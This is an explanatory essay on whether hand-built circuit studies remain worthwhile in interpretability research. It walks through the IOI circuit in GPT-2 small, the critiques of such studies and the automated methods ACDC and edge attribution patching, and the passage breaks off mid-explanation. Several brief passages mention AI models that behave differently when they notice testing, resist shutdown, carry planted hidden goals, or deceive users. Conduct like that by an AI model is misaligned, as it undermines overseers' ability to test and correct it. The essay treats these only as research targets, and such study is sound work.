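# Are Hand-Built Circuit Case Studies Still Worth Doing in Interpretability Research?

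## How a circuit is worked out by hand

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour by how its internal parts work. They often do this by identifying a circuit, a subgraph of the model's components and connections that they believe produces a particular behaviour. In a hand-built circuit case study, researchers choose one narrow behaviour of a language model, find its circuit through experiments they design themselves, and assign each component a role. This kind of study took shape in 2022 and 2023, mostly on small models. Critics find it slow and narrow, and would rather leave the work to algorithms or judge it by practical results. Defenders reply that the field got many of its concepts from these studies, and that researchers need the results to check automated methods.

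The usual example of a hand-built circuit study is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which already contains nearly everything people now argue about in such studies. It examines how GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The researchers called this task indirect object identification, or IOI.

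### The parts of the model

A transformer, the kind of network behind GPT-2 and its successors, reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for coming next. Each position in the text has its own vector of numbers. Every layer adds something to that vector, and the running sum is called the residual stream. Leaving out some normalisation steps, Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update at layer l as

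h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

where a is the output of the layer's attention heads and f the output of its MLP layer. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a weight for every position up to the current one, and these weights are its attention pattern; then it adds a transformed mixture of what it finds there. Three vectors govern this: a query at the current position and keys at the other positions fix the weights, and values supply the content. An MLP layer cannot look at other positions. It transforms what the residual stream already holds at its own.

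GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP layer, for a total of 144 heads. "Head 9.6" means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero. Every component only adds to the residual stream, so the final logits depend on a sum of separate contributions. A researcher can therefore start at the output and look for the contributions that mattered.

### A task, a number and a contrast

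Wang and colleagues picked IOI because it is a real piece of English grammar and because a simple procedure solves it. The procedure is to give whichever of the two names is not the subject of the last clause. They wrote fifteen sentence templates and filled them with common first names, places and objects, each one token long so that positions lined up across prompts.

They then measured the model's performance by the logit difference, which is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Over 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name, and the right name outscored the wrong one 99.3% of the time. But the model's average probability for the right name was only 49%, because other words also receive some of the probability. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a later study that also uses IOI as its test case,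 reports an accuracy of roughly 80% for GPT-2 small. These figures are all correct, but a circuit found using the logit difference explains how the model chooses between the two names, not why it produces a name there at all.

The last thing needed was a contrasting set of prompts that keeps the grammar but removes the clue. Each prompt uses three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". No name repeats, so there is no right answer.

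### Ablation and patching

Ablation replaces a component's output with something uninformative to see what changes. Setting the output to zero is not a very good way to do this, because later components may rely on the average output as a baseline. Wang and colleagues got noisy results that way and used mean ablation instead, which replaces the output with its average over the contrasting prompts. Averaging over the IOI prompts themselves would have preserved the information that a name is repeated, since every IOI prompt repeats one.

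Activation patching is more targeted. The researcher runs the model on the original prompt and on a contrasting one, stores each component's output, and reruns the original prompt, replacing one component's output with its value from the contrasting run. If the logit difference drops, the component carried something the answer depends on. But the swap also disturbs every later component, so the drop could reflect either a direct influence on the answer or one that passes through other heads.

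Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced for this purpose, confines the swap to the connection between a chosen sender and a chosen receiver. It takes four runs:

1. Run the contrasting prompt and store all activations.
2. Run the original prompt and store all activations.
3. Run the original prompt again with every head held at its stored original output, except the sender, which gets its value from the contrasting prompt. Let the MLP layers recompute, and save the input that the receiver would now get.
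4. Run the original prompt once more, give the receiver that saved input, let everything after it compute normally, and read off the logit difference.

Holding the other heads' outputs fixed in the third run blocks every path through them. For each connection they tested, Wang and colleagues averaged the result over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

### Tracing back from the answer

They began at the output, patching the path from each of the 144 heads, one at a time, to the final logits. Only a few heads had much effect on the logit difference. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 made it fall sharply, and patching 10.7 or 11.10 made it rise.

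At the last position, the first three heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on "Mary". Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads copy whatever name they attend to, and tested this in two ways. First, they checked whether more attention to a name went with more output in favour of that name, and found a correlation above 0.81. Second, they fed the stored representation of a name straight through the part of the head that writes to the residual stream, as if the head were attending to nothing else. The same name came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. They named the three Name Mover Heads. The two heads with the opposite effect passed the mirror-image test, and they named them Negative Name Mover Heads. It is unclear why a model should have heads that push down the right answer, but Wang and colleagues speculate that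 they keep it from being overconfident when it is wrong.

The next receiver was the query of the Name Movers, since the query settles where they look. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 affected it. With those four patched, the Name Movers paid more attention to the first "John" and less to "Mary", so the four evidently steer attention away from the subject, and they got the name S-Inhibition Heads. To learn what these heads pass on, the team built six variants of the prompts in which either the subject's name or its position was intact, scrambled or inverted. The results came close to a simple sum:

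logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

with 1 for an intact signal, −1 for an inverted one and 0 for a name replaced at random. With both signals intact the formula gives 3.30, where the measured value was 3.55; with both inverted it gives −3.30, against a measured −3.16. So the message is mostly "avoid that place" and only secondarily "avoid that name". Nobody would have guessed this from the task, and it took a purpose-built experiment to find out.

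One more step back led to heads that act at the second "John". Some attend to the first "John", and others attend to the token just after it. The second pattern is characteristic of induction heads, which were known from earlier work. When a text contains [A][B] and later [A] again, an induction head at the second [A] attends to [B]. Induction heads depend on Previous Token Heads, and path patching found two.

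To check for missed copies, Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Movers together. The logit difference should have collapsed, but it fell by only 5% because other heads, which contribute little when the Name Movers are intact, had taken over the copying. The team kept eight of them as Backup Name Mover Heads. They suggested, without testing it, that the cause might be dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of a network at random.

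The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
| Induction | 4 | Supply the same signal by attending to the token after the first "John" |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | At the last position, turn the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
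| Name Mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Copy the name when the Name Movers are ablated |

Together they carry out a three-step algorithm: identify the names so far (Mary, John, John), remove any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

### Scoring the circuit

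A neat explanation like this could still be false or incomplete, and the study's three tests for checking it may be its most widely copied contribution. F(M) is the average logit difference of the full model, and F(C) is the average when only the heads in circuit C run normally and all other heads are mean-ablated.

Faithfulness is the gap between the full model's score and the circuit's, |F(M) − F(C)|, and a small gap is good. The full model scored 3.56 and the gap was 0.46, so the circuit alone scored 3.10. This is 87% of the full model's score, the figure that people usually quote. That figure applies to this way of ablating. In their review of the field, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note later evidence that faithfulness scores depend on how the researcher intervenes.

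Faithfulness can be high for a circuit that misses half the mechanism. Suppose a model has two identical circuits running in parallel, either of which is enough to give the answer. A researcher who finds only one will get a perfect score. Completeness is meant to catch this. For every subset K of the circuit, the quantity

|F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)|

should be small, where "∖ K" means that the components in K are ablated too. In other words, circuit and model should break in the same way. Nobody can try every subset of 26 heads, so Wang and colleagues sampled. With random subsets and with whole classes of heads, the gaps stayed small. When they searched greedily for the worst case, adding one head at a time to K, they reached gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's whole score. These damaging subsets mixed heads from different classes and suggested no obvious repair. By its own completeness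 test, then, the circuit fails, and Wang and colleagues say so.

Minimality guards against padding. For every component v in the circuit there should be some subset K of the others for which removing v makes a real difference:

|F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)|

should be large. Take S-Inhibition Head 7.9. With the other three S-Inhibition Heads ablated, the circuit scores 0.92; with 7.9 ablated as well, it scores 0.24. The difference of 0.68 is 19% of the model's 3.56. At the other end, Backup Name Mover 9.0 moves the score from 0.45 to 0.41, about 1%, and the team counted that as enough. Note also that the bars around the formula discard the sign. Ablating Name Mover 9.6 after the other two Name Movers raised the score, from 1.91 to 2.11, and this too counts in its favour.

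A circuit can score better on faithfulness and still be the poorer account. In the same study, Wang and colleagues scored a naive circuit that leaves out the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller and therefore better than the full circuit's 0.46. Only the completeness tests that used random subsets and whole classes of heads showed that the naive circuit was worse. Under the greedy search, the two did about equally badly.

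Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict when the model would make mistakes. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well should make it choose wrongly more often. As predicted, adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong choices from 0.7% to 23.4%, while an extra mention of "John" lowered it to 0.4%. The researchers concede, though, that someone could have thought of such prompts without knowing the circuit.

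### What the study left out

The biggest gap is the MLP layers. All 26 components are heads, and the 87% was measured with every MLP layer still running. Ablating any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but ablating all eleven together brought the logit difference down to −1.1, so the wrong name now had a higher logit than the right one. The task therefore depends on something in those layers that the study does not identify.

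Wang and colleagues also left some smaller questions open. They could not explain why the S-Inhibition Heads attend where they do. They did not investigate how the induction heads serve their purpose in this circuit, which differs from the one they were named for. They skipped some checks on the weights for the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads for lack of time. In a first look at the next larger model, GPT-2 medium, they also found a small set of heads acting directly on the output, but not all of those heads attended to the two names.

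### The studies around it

Before IOI, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that induction heads play a major part in how models learn from their prompts in general, in large models as well as tiny ones. Several case studies followed IOI. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) examined prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible ending is any number above 32. It traced GPT-2 small's behaviour to heads that pick up the start year and MLP layers that make later years more likely, a circuit that kept 89.5% of the model's performance. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) reproduced the IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium and found that it shares about 78% of its heads with the circuit for naming the colour of an object in a list. *Fine-Tuning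 Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama-7B, a model roughly sixty times the size of GPT-2 small, and attributed its ability to recall which box holds which object to 72 heads in four groups. *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) found eight heads in three groups that GPT-2 small uses to turn three words into their initials.

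### Where a person decides

Much of this procedure is mechanical. Once someone has fixed the prompts and the metric, a computer can patch 144 heads without supervision, and automated circuit discovery algorithms now do this. But researchers make several choices before and after the patching, and each affects the result.

The behaviour comes first. Rai and colleagues advise newcomers to pick one at which the model already does well, since otherwise there may be no mechanism to find. Sharkey and colleagues observe that researchers have also picked tasks for being easy to define and study. The prompts then get trimmed to suit the method. For the acronym study, García-Carrasco and colleagues started from 6,775 common nouns and kept the 381 that GPT-2 splits into exactly two tokens with the capital letter alone in the first. They had good reason, because patching needs aligned positions, but the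 circuit they found is in the first place a circuit for words like those. (They report the same findings with made-up words of varying length, which helps.)

The researcher next chooses a contrasting prompt. This choice limits what patching can find, because patching can only reveal components whose output differs between the two prompts. Hanna and colleagues replaced the start year's last two digits with "01", which makes any later year a valid answer and so removes the lower limit they wanted to trace. The acronym study shows the effect of this choice most clearly, since it used three contrasts on the same prompts. Changing the current word picked out heads 8.11, 10.10, 9.9 and 11.4, while changing the earlier words picked out 5.8, 8.11 and 10.10, with much weaker effects.

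Researchers also decide what counts as a component. Wang and colleagues looked only at attention heads, which is reasonable for a task that is largely moving a name from one place to another. In the greater-than study, the same choice would have left out the four MLP layers that do the comparison.

The next step is to decide which heads belong to the circuit. Path patching ranks heads but, as Prakash and colleagues point out, gives no clear threshold for how many to include. They took 50, 10, 25 and 5 heads for their four groups, then dropped every head that contributed less than 1%, which left 72 of the 90. Wang and colleagues describe their 2% cut-off for backup heads as arbitrary. These boundaries have also changed between papers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) lists the IOI circuit at 18 heads in six groups, which matches the original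 circuit without its eight backup heads. It lists the entity-tracking circuit at 64 heads, where the original paper has 72.

Deciding what each component does comes last and is the hardest step to write down as a rule. A researcher looks at an attention pattern, guesses what the component does, designs an experiment that could refute the guess, and repeats the process until satisfied. Sharkey and colleagues call this step less formulaic than the earlier ones and say that researchers rely on their intuition for it. They add that papers rarely show the process, only the description it produced. The IOI paper, for example, reports the copying test that the Name Movers passed, but readers can't tell how many guesses about them failed first. Discovery algorithms skip this step and return a subgraph without assigning roles to its components.

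### Three questions in one

"Are these studies worth doing?" can mean at least three things, and arguments about the genre often slide from one to another.

Asking whether hand-built circuit case studies are worth doing can mean asking whether IOI and its successors taught the field something it would otherwise lack, or whether researchers should do another one. Haklay and colleagues say that circuit analysis has typically taken substantial time and more than one researcher. Whether another study is worth that effort depends on what remains to be learned this way and on what the same people would otherwise be doing. Someone could consistently think that the IOI study was well worth the time it took and that a twentieth study like it would be a waste.

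The third meaning is that a person does the work. Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, gave it the components of six published circuits, and let it design its own experiments and describe each component's role. It needed an average of 4.5 rounds per component, and its descriptions often, but not consistently, agreed with the published ones. If such agents become fully reliable, circuit studies would need little human labour, and the objection that they take too much work would mostly go away. The objection that they explain too little would remain, because it applies to a circuit no matter who or what found it.

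## The case against further hand-built studies

Few critics of hand-built circuit studies think the early ones were a mistake. In an early criticism of the genre, published in 2023, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper also called the work valuable and said it had shaped his thinking. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team explained why it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, and thanked Casper among the people who had made such points earlier. Neel Nanda, who leads that team, had worked on circuit studies himself.

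These critics oppose doing many more hand-built studies. They argue, often all at once, that the studies take a lot of labour, rely on convenient tasks and small models, and occupy researchers whose time could be better spent. These objections rest on different premises, so refuting each one would take different evidence.

### Labour

An attempt on a large model gives some idea of the work involved. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. They investigated how the model, once it has identified the right answer to a multiple-choice question, produces the letter labeling that answer.

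Chinchilla has 80 layers of 64 heads, or 5,120 heads in all. Lieberum and colleagues found 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) that supply 80% of the direct push towards the right letter, and sorted the heads into four rough groups. The most interesting group attends to the right letter and copies it. The researchers tried to work out what information these heads use, with mixed results, and most of the circuit that feeds the 45 components remained unknown. They call the manual part of the work "very labor intensive" and recommend automating as much of it as possible, so long as the results stay faithful and complete.

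The effort each study takes is a reason to stop doing them only if a model has an enormous number of behaviours and explaining one does little to reduce the work of explaining the next. If both are true, people working by hand will only ever explain a small fraction of any model, and one more study will hardly change that.

The claim about how much work the next study will take is the less well supported of the two. Merullo and colleagues found a large overlap between two circuits, which suggests that a researcher who has worked out one circuit may have already done much of the work on another. If such reuse is common, the argument from labour would be much weaker.

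Casper argued that the hard part is thinking of a hypothesis about the mechanism, and that case studies avoid this difficulty by picking behaviours whose mechanism a person can guess. He concluded that automating this step was the only kind of mechanistic interpretability that safety researchers should prioritise. Automation has advanced since 2023. Haklay and colleagues built an agent that can propose such hypotheses once someone has told it which components to look at. Google DeepMind lists agents' ability to carry out some investigations for researchers among the field's successes.

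This is the only complaint about doing the work by hand. It also assumes the goal is to cover a large share of a model's behaviour. Someone who studies a circuit to learn what kinds of mechanism a language model can contain does not need to study every circuit.

### Convenient tasks

Casper's best-known target was the IOI study, and he backed his complaint with a counterexample. In his prompt, Alice reminds Bob of Charlie's birthday and mentions that Charlie would like roller skates, and the text ends with "So Bob gave a gift of roller skates to". The right completion is "Charlie". Bob and Charlie are each named twice, so the three-step algorithm that Wang and colleagues ascribe to the model would remove both and answer "Alice". Casper checked that GPT-2 small does answer "Charlie", so on this sentence it must be doing something that the published algorithm leaves out. The circuit therefore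 explains how the model handles a much narrower family of sentences than "indirect object identification" suggests.

Casper concluded from cases like this that researchers choose behaviours for which they expect a neat mechanism and rarely say what else they considered or tried. A run of successful case studies is then weak evidence of how often a randomly chosen behaviour would have a mechanism that people can read. Casper compared this to p-hacking, the practice of running many analyses and reporting only the ones that worked. He added that nobody needs a neural network for problems whose solution a person can easily guess, and that dangerous failures in advanced systems are therefore unlikely to have such simple causes.

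Wang and colleagues openly said they chose IOI partly because it has a simple solution, which is the practice Casper criticizes. Readers don't know how many attempts have failed, and few failures are on record. Tan (2024) describes one in *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*. He looked for the circuit that Gemma-2b, a small Google model, uses to refuse requests, and found little of interest.

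One reply is that scientists normally start with a case they can handle. Mendel worked out the rules of inheritance on pea traits that come in two distinct forms. Most traits are messier, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the peas that every trait is inherited so simply, but he was still right about the traits he studied.

Circuits that researchers chose to study because they were understandable give almost no support to the claim that behaviours of language models generally have mechanisms people can understand. They can still support narrower claims. One sound example is enough to show that some behaviours have such mechanisms, and the way researchers chose the prompts doesn't affect whether particular heads produce a particular behaviour on those prompts.

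Lieberum and colleagues limited their conclusions to the kind of prompt they had tested. They used six topics from a large multiple-choice benchmark and said that they had picked them because Chinchilla did well on them. They also tested their own explanation. They thought that the letter-copying heads detect something like "the Nth item in a list", but when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, their simplified account of the heads recovered only a third to a half of the effect. They reported this as a partial explanation.

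Researchers could fairly easily measure how much the choice of convenient tasks has inflated the published success rate. They could fix a list of behaviours in advance, chosen either at random or by importance, and publish every result, including the failures. If most of the behaviours yielded readable circuits, this objection would no longer hold. The objection is to how tasks are chosen, not to working by hand, because a discovery algorithm run only on convenient tasks would inflate the success rate just as much.

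Casper also wanted researchers to work on practical tasks, such as finding flaws planted in a model. That has partly happened. Researchers have since trained a hidden goal into a model and had colleagues who did not know the goal try to discover it, which Google DeepMind considers a good test of understanding. But IOI is still a standard test case in papers from 2026. At the end of 2024, Tan called it "pretty damning" that IOI was, in his view, still the most interesting circuit anyone had found in a language model.

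### Small models and simple tasks

Google DeepMind worries that models like GPT-2 small are so artificial and so far from current systems that researchers can easily end up studying quirks that occur nowhere else. Tan argues that companies now deploy a transformer surrounded by tools, helper programs and extra computation at the time of answering, so explaining a circuit in the transformer explains only one part of the system. Current models also often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, choosing each word partly at random. Google DeepMind says the usual methods, which trace a single pass through the network, often fail on this kind of reasoning.

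The Chinchilla study helps separate the problem of model size from the problem of task simplicity. Lieberum and colleagues found that attributing logits to components, inspecting attention patterns and patching activations still worked in a model with 70 billion parameters. But the task was again a simple algorithm of the kind these methods had handled before, and the team deliberately did not study how the model knows the right answer.

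Their figures also contain a good argument for studying large models. The 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time, while a version with 7 billion parameters managed 26%, where blind guessing gives 25%. No amount of careful work on the smaller model could have uncovered this circuit, since the smaller model can't do the task. (Lieberum and colleagues suspect that this has more to do with how rare multiple-choice questions are in the training data than with any inherent difficulty.)

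Tan argues that if the field's methods worked well, researchers would by now have mapped many interesting circuits in models of 7 billion parameters. He says he has seen only one paper that claims to have found any circuit in a model that large. He is right that there were few such papers, though he overlooked at least two, the Chinchilla study and Prakash and colleagues' work on Llama-7B.

The argument so far is against a choice of model and task, so a researcher could answer it by choosing others. It would also weaken if circuits found in small models reliably appeared in large ones, which researchers can measure.

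Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) do not think a better choice of model would help. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, their essay on the commentary site AI Frontiers, describes large networks as complex systems, in which huge numbers of weakly connected parts together produce behaviour that none shows alone. On this view, nobody should expect to understand an AI model by following its components, just as meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following molecules.

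They also argue that an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind must leave out a great deal. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while such an explanation might be a paragraph long, which is less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph really captured what the model does, someone could presumably have built a far simpler model in the first place. The explanation mostly leaves out unusual cases, which are often the ones where the risks arise.

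This is a serious argument against trying to explain a whole model. It is weaker against a case study, which tries to explain one behaviour, because a single behaviour may well be simple even if the whole model is not. The point about unusual cases applies better to case studies. Casper's sentence about Charlie is one such case, and the IOI algorithm gets it wrong. To answer Hendrycks and Hiscott on this point, researchers would need circuit explanations that correctly predict what a model does with unusual inputs.

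In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Nanda answered the general complaint about the wrong level of analysis. He said that cells are tiny compared with bodies, yet cell biology has given us cancer treatments, though he admitted that anyone can find an analogy to suit their position. His better point was that no atom corresponds to the economic forces in wartime Britain, whereas models sometimes have a single direction in their activations that corresponds to something comparably abstract.

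Hendrycks and Hiscott's other main argument is the field's track record. They call its returns "roughly nonexistent", but most of their examples concern related methods. Of the five lines of research their AI Frontiers essay covers, only the Chinchilla study, which they describe as a months-long effort, is a hand-built circuit study. The other four are images of what makes a neuron respond, maps of which parts of an input matter to a model, readings of single neurons in the language model BERT, and sparse autoencoders, which learn their features automatically.

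Their argument would count equally against circuits that an algorithm found, so it gives no reason to prefer automated circuit discovery to hand work. They instead recommend representation engineering, an approach Hendrycks helped develop that reads and adjusts patterns of activity across many neurons. They want the field to scale down mechanistic interpretability but do not call for ending it.

### Other uses of the same people's time

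A critic can accept that the next circuit study would be accurate, and even interesting, and still think the researchers should work on something else. A team at Google DeepMind has made this argument in the most detail. The team wants to help artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) go well, through research that proves useful within about ten years and preferably within two to five. It also believes that researchers easily fool themselves about whether they are making progress, and that they advance faster when something outside their own theories can prove them wrong.

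The team therefore asks researchers to start from what it calls a North Star, an intermediate goal that would clearly help with AGI, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when they notice that someone is testing them. Since future models aren't available, the researchers then need a proxy task, an objective test on today's models. In this example, they could try to suppress the behaviour in a current model that already shows it. A proxy task is good if succeeding at it would convince the researchers that they had come closer to the North Star. The task can be a benchmark, but a prediction that could turn out false is enough if it concerns more than interpretability's own concepts.

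The team still sees a place for curiosity-driven research, but advises researchers to set a fixed period for exploration, and aims for two weeks in its own work. After that, they should look for a proxy task that confirms what they think they have found. If they can't find one, they should move on or extend the period once. The two weeks can be adjusted because experiments take longer in some areas. The team also describes a small group at Anthropic that did well after a month or two without a clear goal, but attributes this to unusually good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers don't have.

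The team advises researchers to try the simplest methods first. These include asking the model questions, reading its written reasoning, training a simple classifier on its activations, and adding a vector to them. Researchers should turn to something more elaborate only when these fail. The team bases this advice partly on its disappointment with sparse autoencoders, and partly on investigations of test awareness and resistance to shutdown in which simple methods were enough. Tracing a circuit by hand therefore comes late in the order. But the order depends on how much effort a method takes, and the team says that anyone who can already generate attribution graphs easily should use them as a standard tool.

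Google DeepMind recommends exploring in a "robustly useful setting", meaning one that looks worthwhile from several points of view, resembles future systems in important ways, and is likely to produce both interesting findings and good proxy tasks. Its examples include the computations of reasoning models and real cases of deception by deployed models. A researcher who explores such a setting with only a vague plan has a fair chance of learning something important.

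The team leaves GPT-2 small off the list because it expects vague exploration on that model to turn up mostly quirks. It says projects on such models can be great, but it holds them to a higher standard and requires a convincing North Star and proxy task.

The IOI study would do only moderately well by this standard. Its successful prediction about extra mentions of "Mary" is a proper test of its explanation, but Wang and colleagues did not connect the result to a larger safety goal, which the standard also requires. A new study on GPT-2 small might do better if it were meant to supply a reference answer for testing automated methods, since the team welcomes datasets and infrastructure that help later work on proxy tasks.

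In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described how his team chooses projects through a series of filters. The team starts with everything that might help AGI go well, then narrows this in turn to what seems essential, what interpretability researchers are especially suited to do, and what they can test on today's models. A typical study of a grammatical task in a small model passes the last two filters easily but the first two only with difficulty.

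Google DeepMind's conclusion is more modest than the word "pivot" suggests. It calls ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several, says that it cannot rule out success with more time, and does not ask people to stop. It claims that the marginal researcher, meaning the next person who has to decide what to work on, is more likely to have an impact with proxy tasks on modern models. Let V(n) be the total value of having n people do hand-built circuit studies, and W(m) the total value of having m people do task-driven work. One person should switch if

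W(m + 1) − W(m) > V(n) − V(n − 1)

that is, if the task-driven work gains more from one extra person than the circuit studies lose. This can be true even if V(n), the value of all the circuit studies together, is very large. It also depends on n and m, so the advice could be right today and wrong once enough people have followed it.

The team admits it doesn't know these numbers well. It has the impression that most of the field prefers curiosity-driven science and that such work is over-represented because researchers enjoy it. It finds it hard to tell whether too many people work on ambitious reverse-engineering in particular. Its members agree that some fraction of researchers should do undirected research, but disagree about how much the field needs. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda was more direct about hand-built studies. He said that interpreting small algorithmic tasks "isn't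 super productive anymore", but also that he wouldn't call any level of analysis useless and wanted the field to be diverse.

The argument has less force for people with other aims. The team accepts that its urgency won't persuade anyone who is confident that AGI is far off. It also accepts that North Stars matter less to someone who mainly wants to understand networks scientifically, although it would still want that person to test their findings. Individual talent and motivation matter too. Tan left mechanistic interpretability after six months, and he blames his slow progress partly on a lack of mentorship but mostly on his own lack of motivation. Someone who is very good at tracing circuits and mediocre at everything else might reasonably stay. And if circuit studies began to beat simpler methods on proxy tasks, researchers following the team's own rules would do more of them.

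These arguments are compatible with slow, careful work by people. Google DeepMind lists the "deep dive" among the strengths of interpretability researchers, meaning a long investigation into why a model behaved in a particular way, using whatever tools the question needs. By its criteria, a hand-built circuit study of some worrying behaviour in a current model would be a good project if the researchers had tried simpler methods first.

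## The case for automated search and sparse replacement models

Google DeepMind's team puts circuit tracing late in its order of methods because it takes so much effort. If a computer could find a circuit in an afternoon, that reason and much of the complaint about labour would go away. Several groups have worked towards this since 2023. They agree with Wang and colleagues that a circuit is the right thing to look for, but they think the search should be automated.

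Some of these groups keep attention heads and MLP layers as the components and use an algorithm to select the connections between them. Others replace the MLP layers with learned features that are easier to interpret, then trace how the features affect one another.

### Deleting connections one at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), an algorithm that automates the repeated patching. People still choose the behaviour, prompts, metric and components.

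ACDC treats the model as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads and MLP layers, plus the input and the final output. The residual stream connects each component to every later one. Each head has separate inputs for its query, keys and values.

Even GPT-2 small has many of these connections. A head in layer l can receive information from the model's input and from 13 components (12 heads and an MLP layer) in each of the l layers before it, so each of the head's three inputs has 1 + 13l possible senders. That gives 31,320 connections across all 144 heads. The MLP layers add 1,014 and the final output adds 157, for a total of 32,491. Conmy and colleagues give the figure as 32,000.

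The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Run the contrasting prompts and store all activations. Start with the complete graph as the candidate circuit H, and choose a threshold τ.
2. Go through the components in order, from the output back to the input.
3. For each connection into the current component, delete it provisionally by giving the receiver what the sender produced on the contrasting prompt. Do the same for all connections already deleted.
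4. Compare the result with the full model G. Make the deletion permanent if D(G‖H without the connection) − D(G‖H) < τ, and otherwise restore the connection.
5. When every connection has had its turn, return whatever remains.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. It uses the model's probabilities for every possible next token, so unlike the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", it also reflects whether a circuit produces a name at all.

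Working backwards from the output keeps irrelevant early parts out of the circuit. Once the algorithm has deleted every connection out of a component, that component can no longer affect the output, so the algorithm deletes the connections into it as well. A higher threshold τ allows more deletions and so produces a smaller circuit.

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 connections, about 0.2% of the total. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and ACDC recovered all five types of component in their circuit. This is a good result for a procedure that has no information about years or numbers. Researchers also tried ACDC on a new question, how GPT-2 small chooses between "he" and "she", and the results led them to some surprising token positions.

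The algorithm was worse at finding components that work against the right answer. When Conmy and colleagues ran it on IOI with the logit difference as its metric, it never recovered the Negative Name Movers. These heads lower the logit difference, so a search that keeps only the components that maintain a high value drops them. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the metric, it found them only at very low thresholds.

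Results also depended heavily on the settings. On two tiny transformers that implement a known algorithm, ACDC recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly when it replaced them with activations from contrasting inputs. On IOI the logit difference gave worse results than the divergence, while on a task about Python documentation the task's own metric worked well. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that different samples of the same kind of prompt can also give different circuits. A researcher who doesn't already know the answer has no obvious way to tell which setting is right.

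ACDC also takes a lot of compute. It has to run the model once per connection, so GPT-2 small needs 32,491 runs for each prompt, and the same again for each new threshold. The published algorithm tests each connection only once, so the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of connections, not with its square, as Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) say in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*. But the number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components. By the same count as above, a model with Chinchilla's 80 layers of 64 heads has about 40 million connections.

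### Estimating all the effects at once

A faster method, edge attribution patching or EAP, estimates what patching each connection would do without actually patching it. Suppose component u sends x_u to component v on the original prompt and x_u′ on the contrasting one. Since the residual stream is a sum, patching this connection just adds x_u′ − x_u to v's input, x_v. If L is the metric, then for any small change Δ in the input,

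L(x_v + Δ) ≈ L(x_v) + Δᵀ · ∂L/∂x_v

The last factor is the gradient, a list of how fast L changes with each number in x_v. The superscript T means that one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Putting in x_u′ − x_u for Δ gives the drop in the metric that patching would cause:

L(x_v) − L(x_v + x_u′ − x_u) ≈ (x_u − x_u′)ᵀ · ∂L/∂x_v

The score of a connection is the change in activation times the gradient, as Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) state in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. One run on each prompt gives all the changes in activation. A single backward pass, the same computation developers use to train networks, gives the gradients for every receiver. Each of the 32,491 scores then takes very little arithmetic.

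This first-order approximation treats L as a straight line, which can give badly wrong scores. Suppose the metric rises with a component's input until both reach 1, then stays flat. The input is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrasting prompt. Patching would lower the metric from 1 to 0, so the connection matters. But the gradient at 3 is 0, so the score is 3 × 0 = 0, and EAP would discard the connection. Something like this can happen with an attention head that already puts nearly all its weight on one word. A small change to its input makes no difference, but a large one could make it attend elsewhere.

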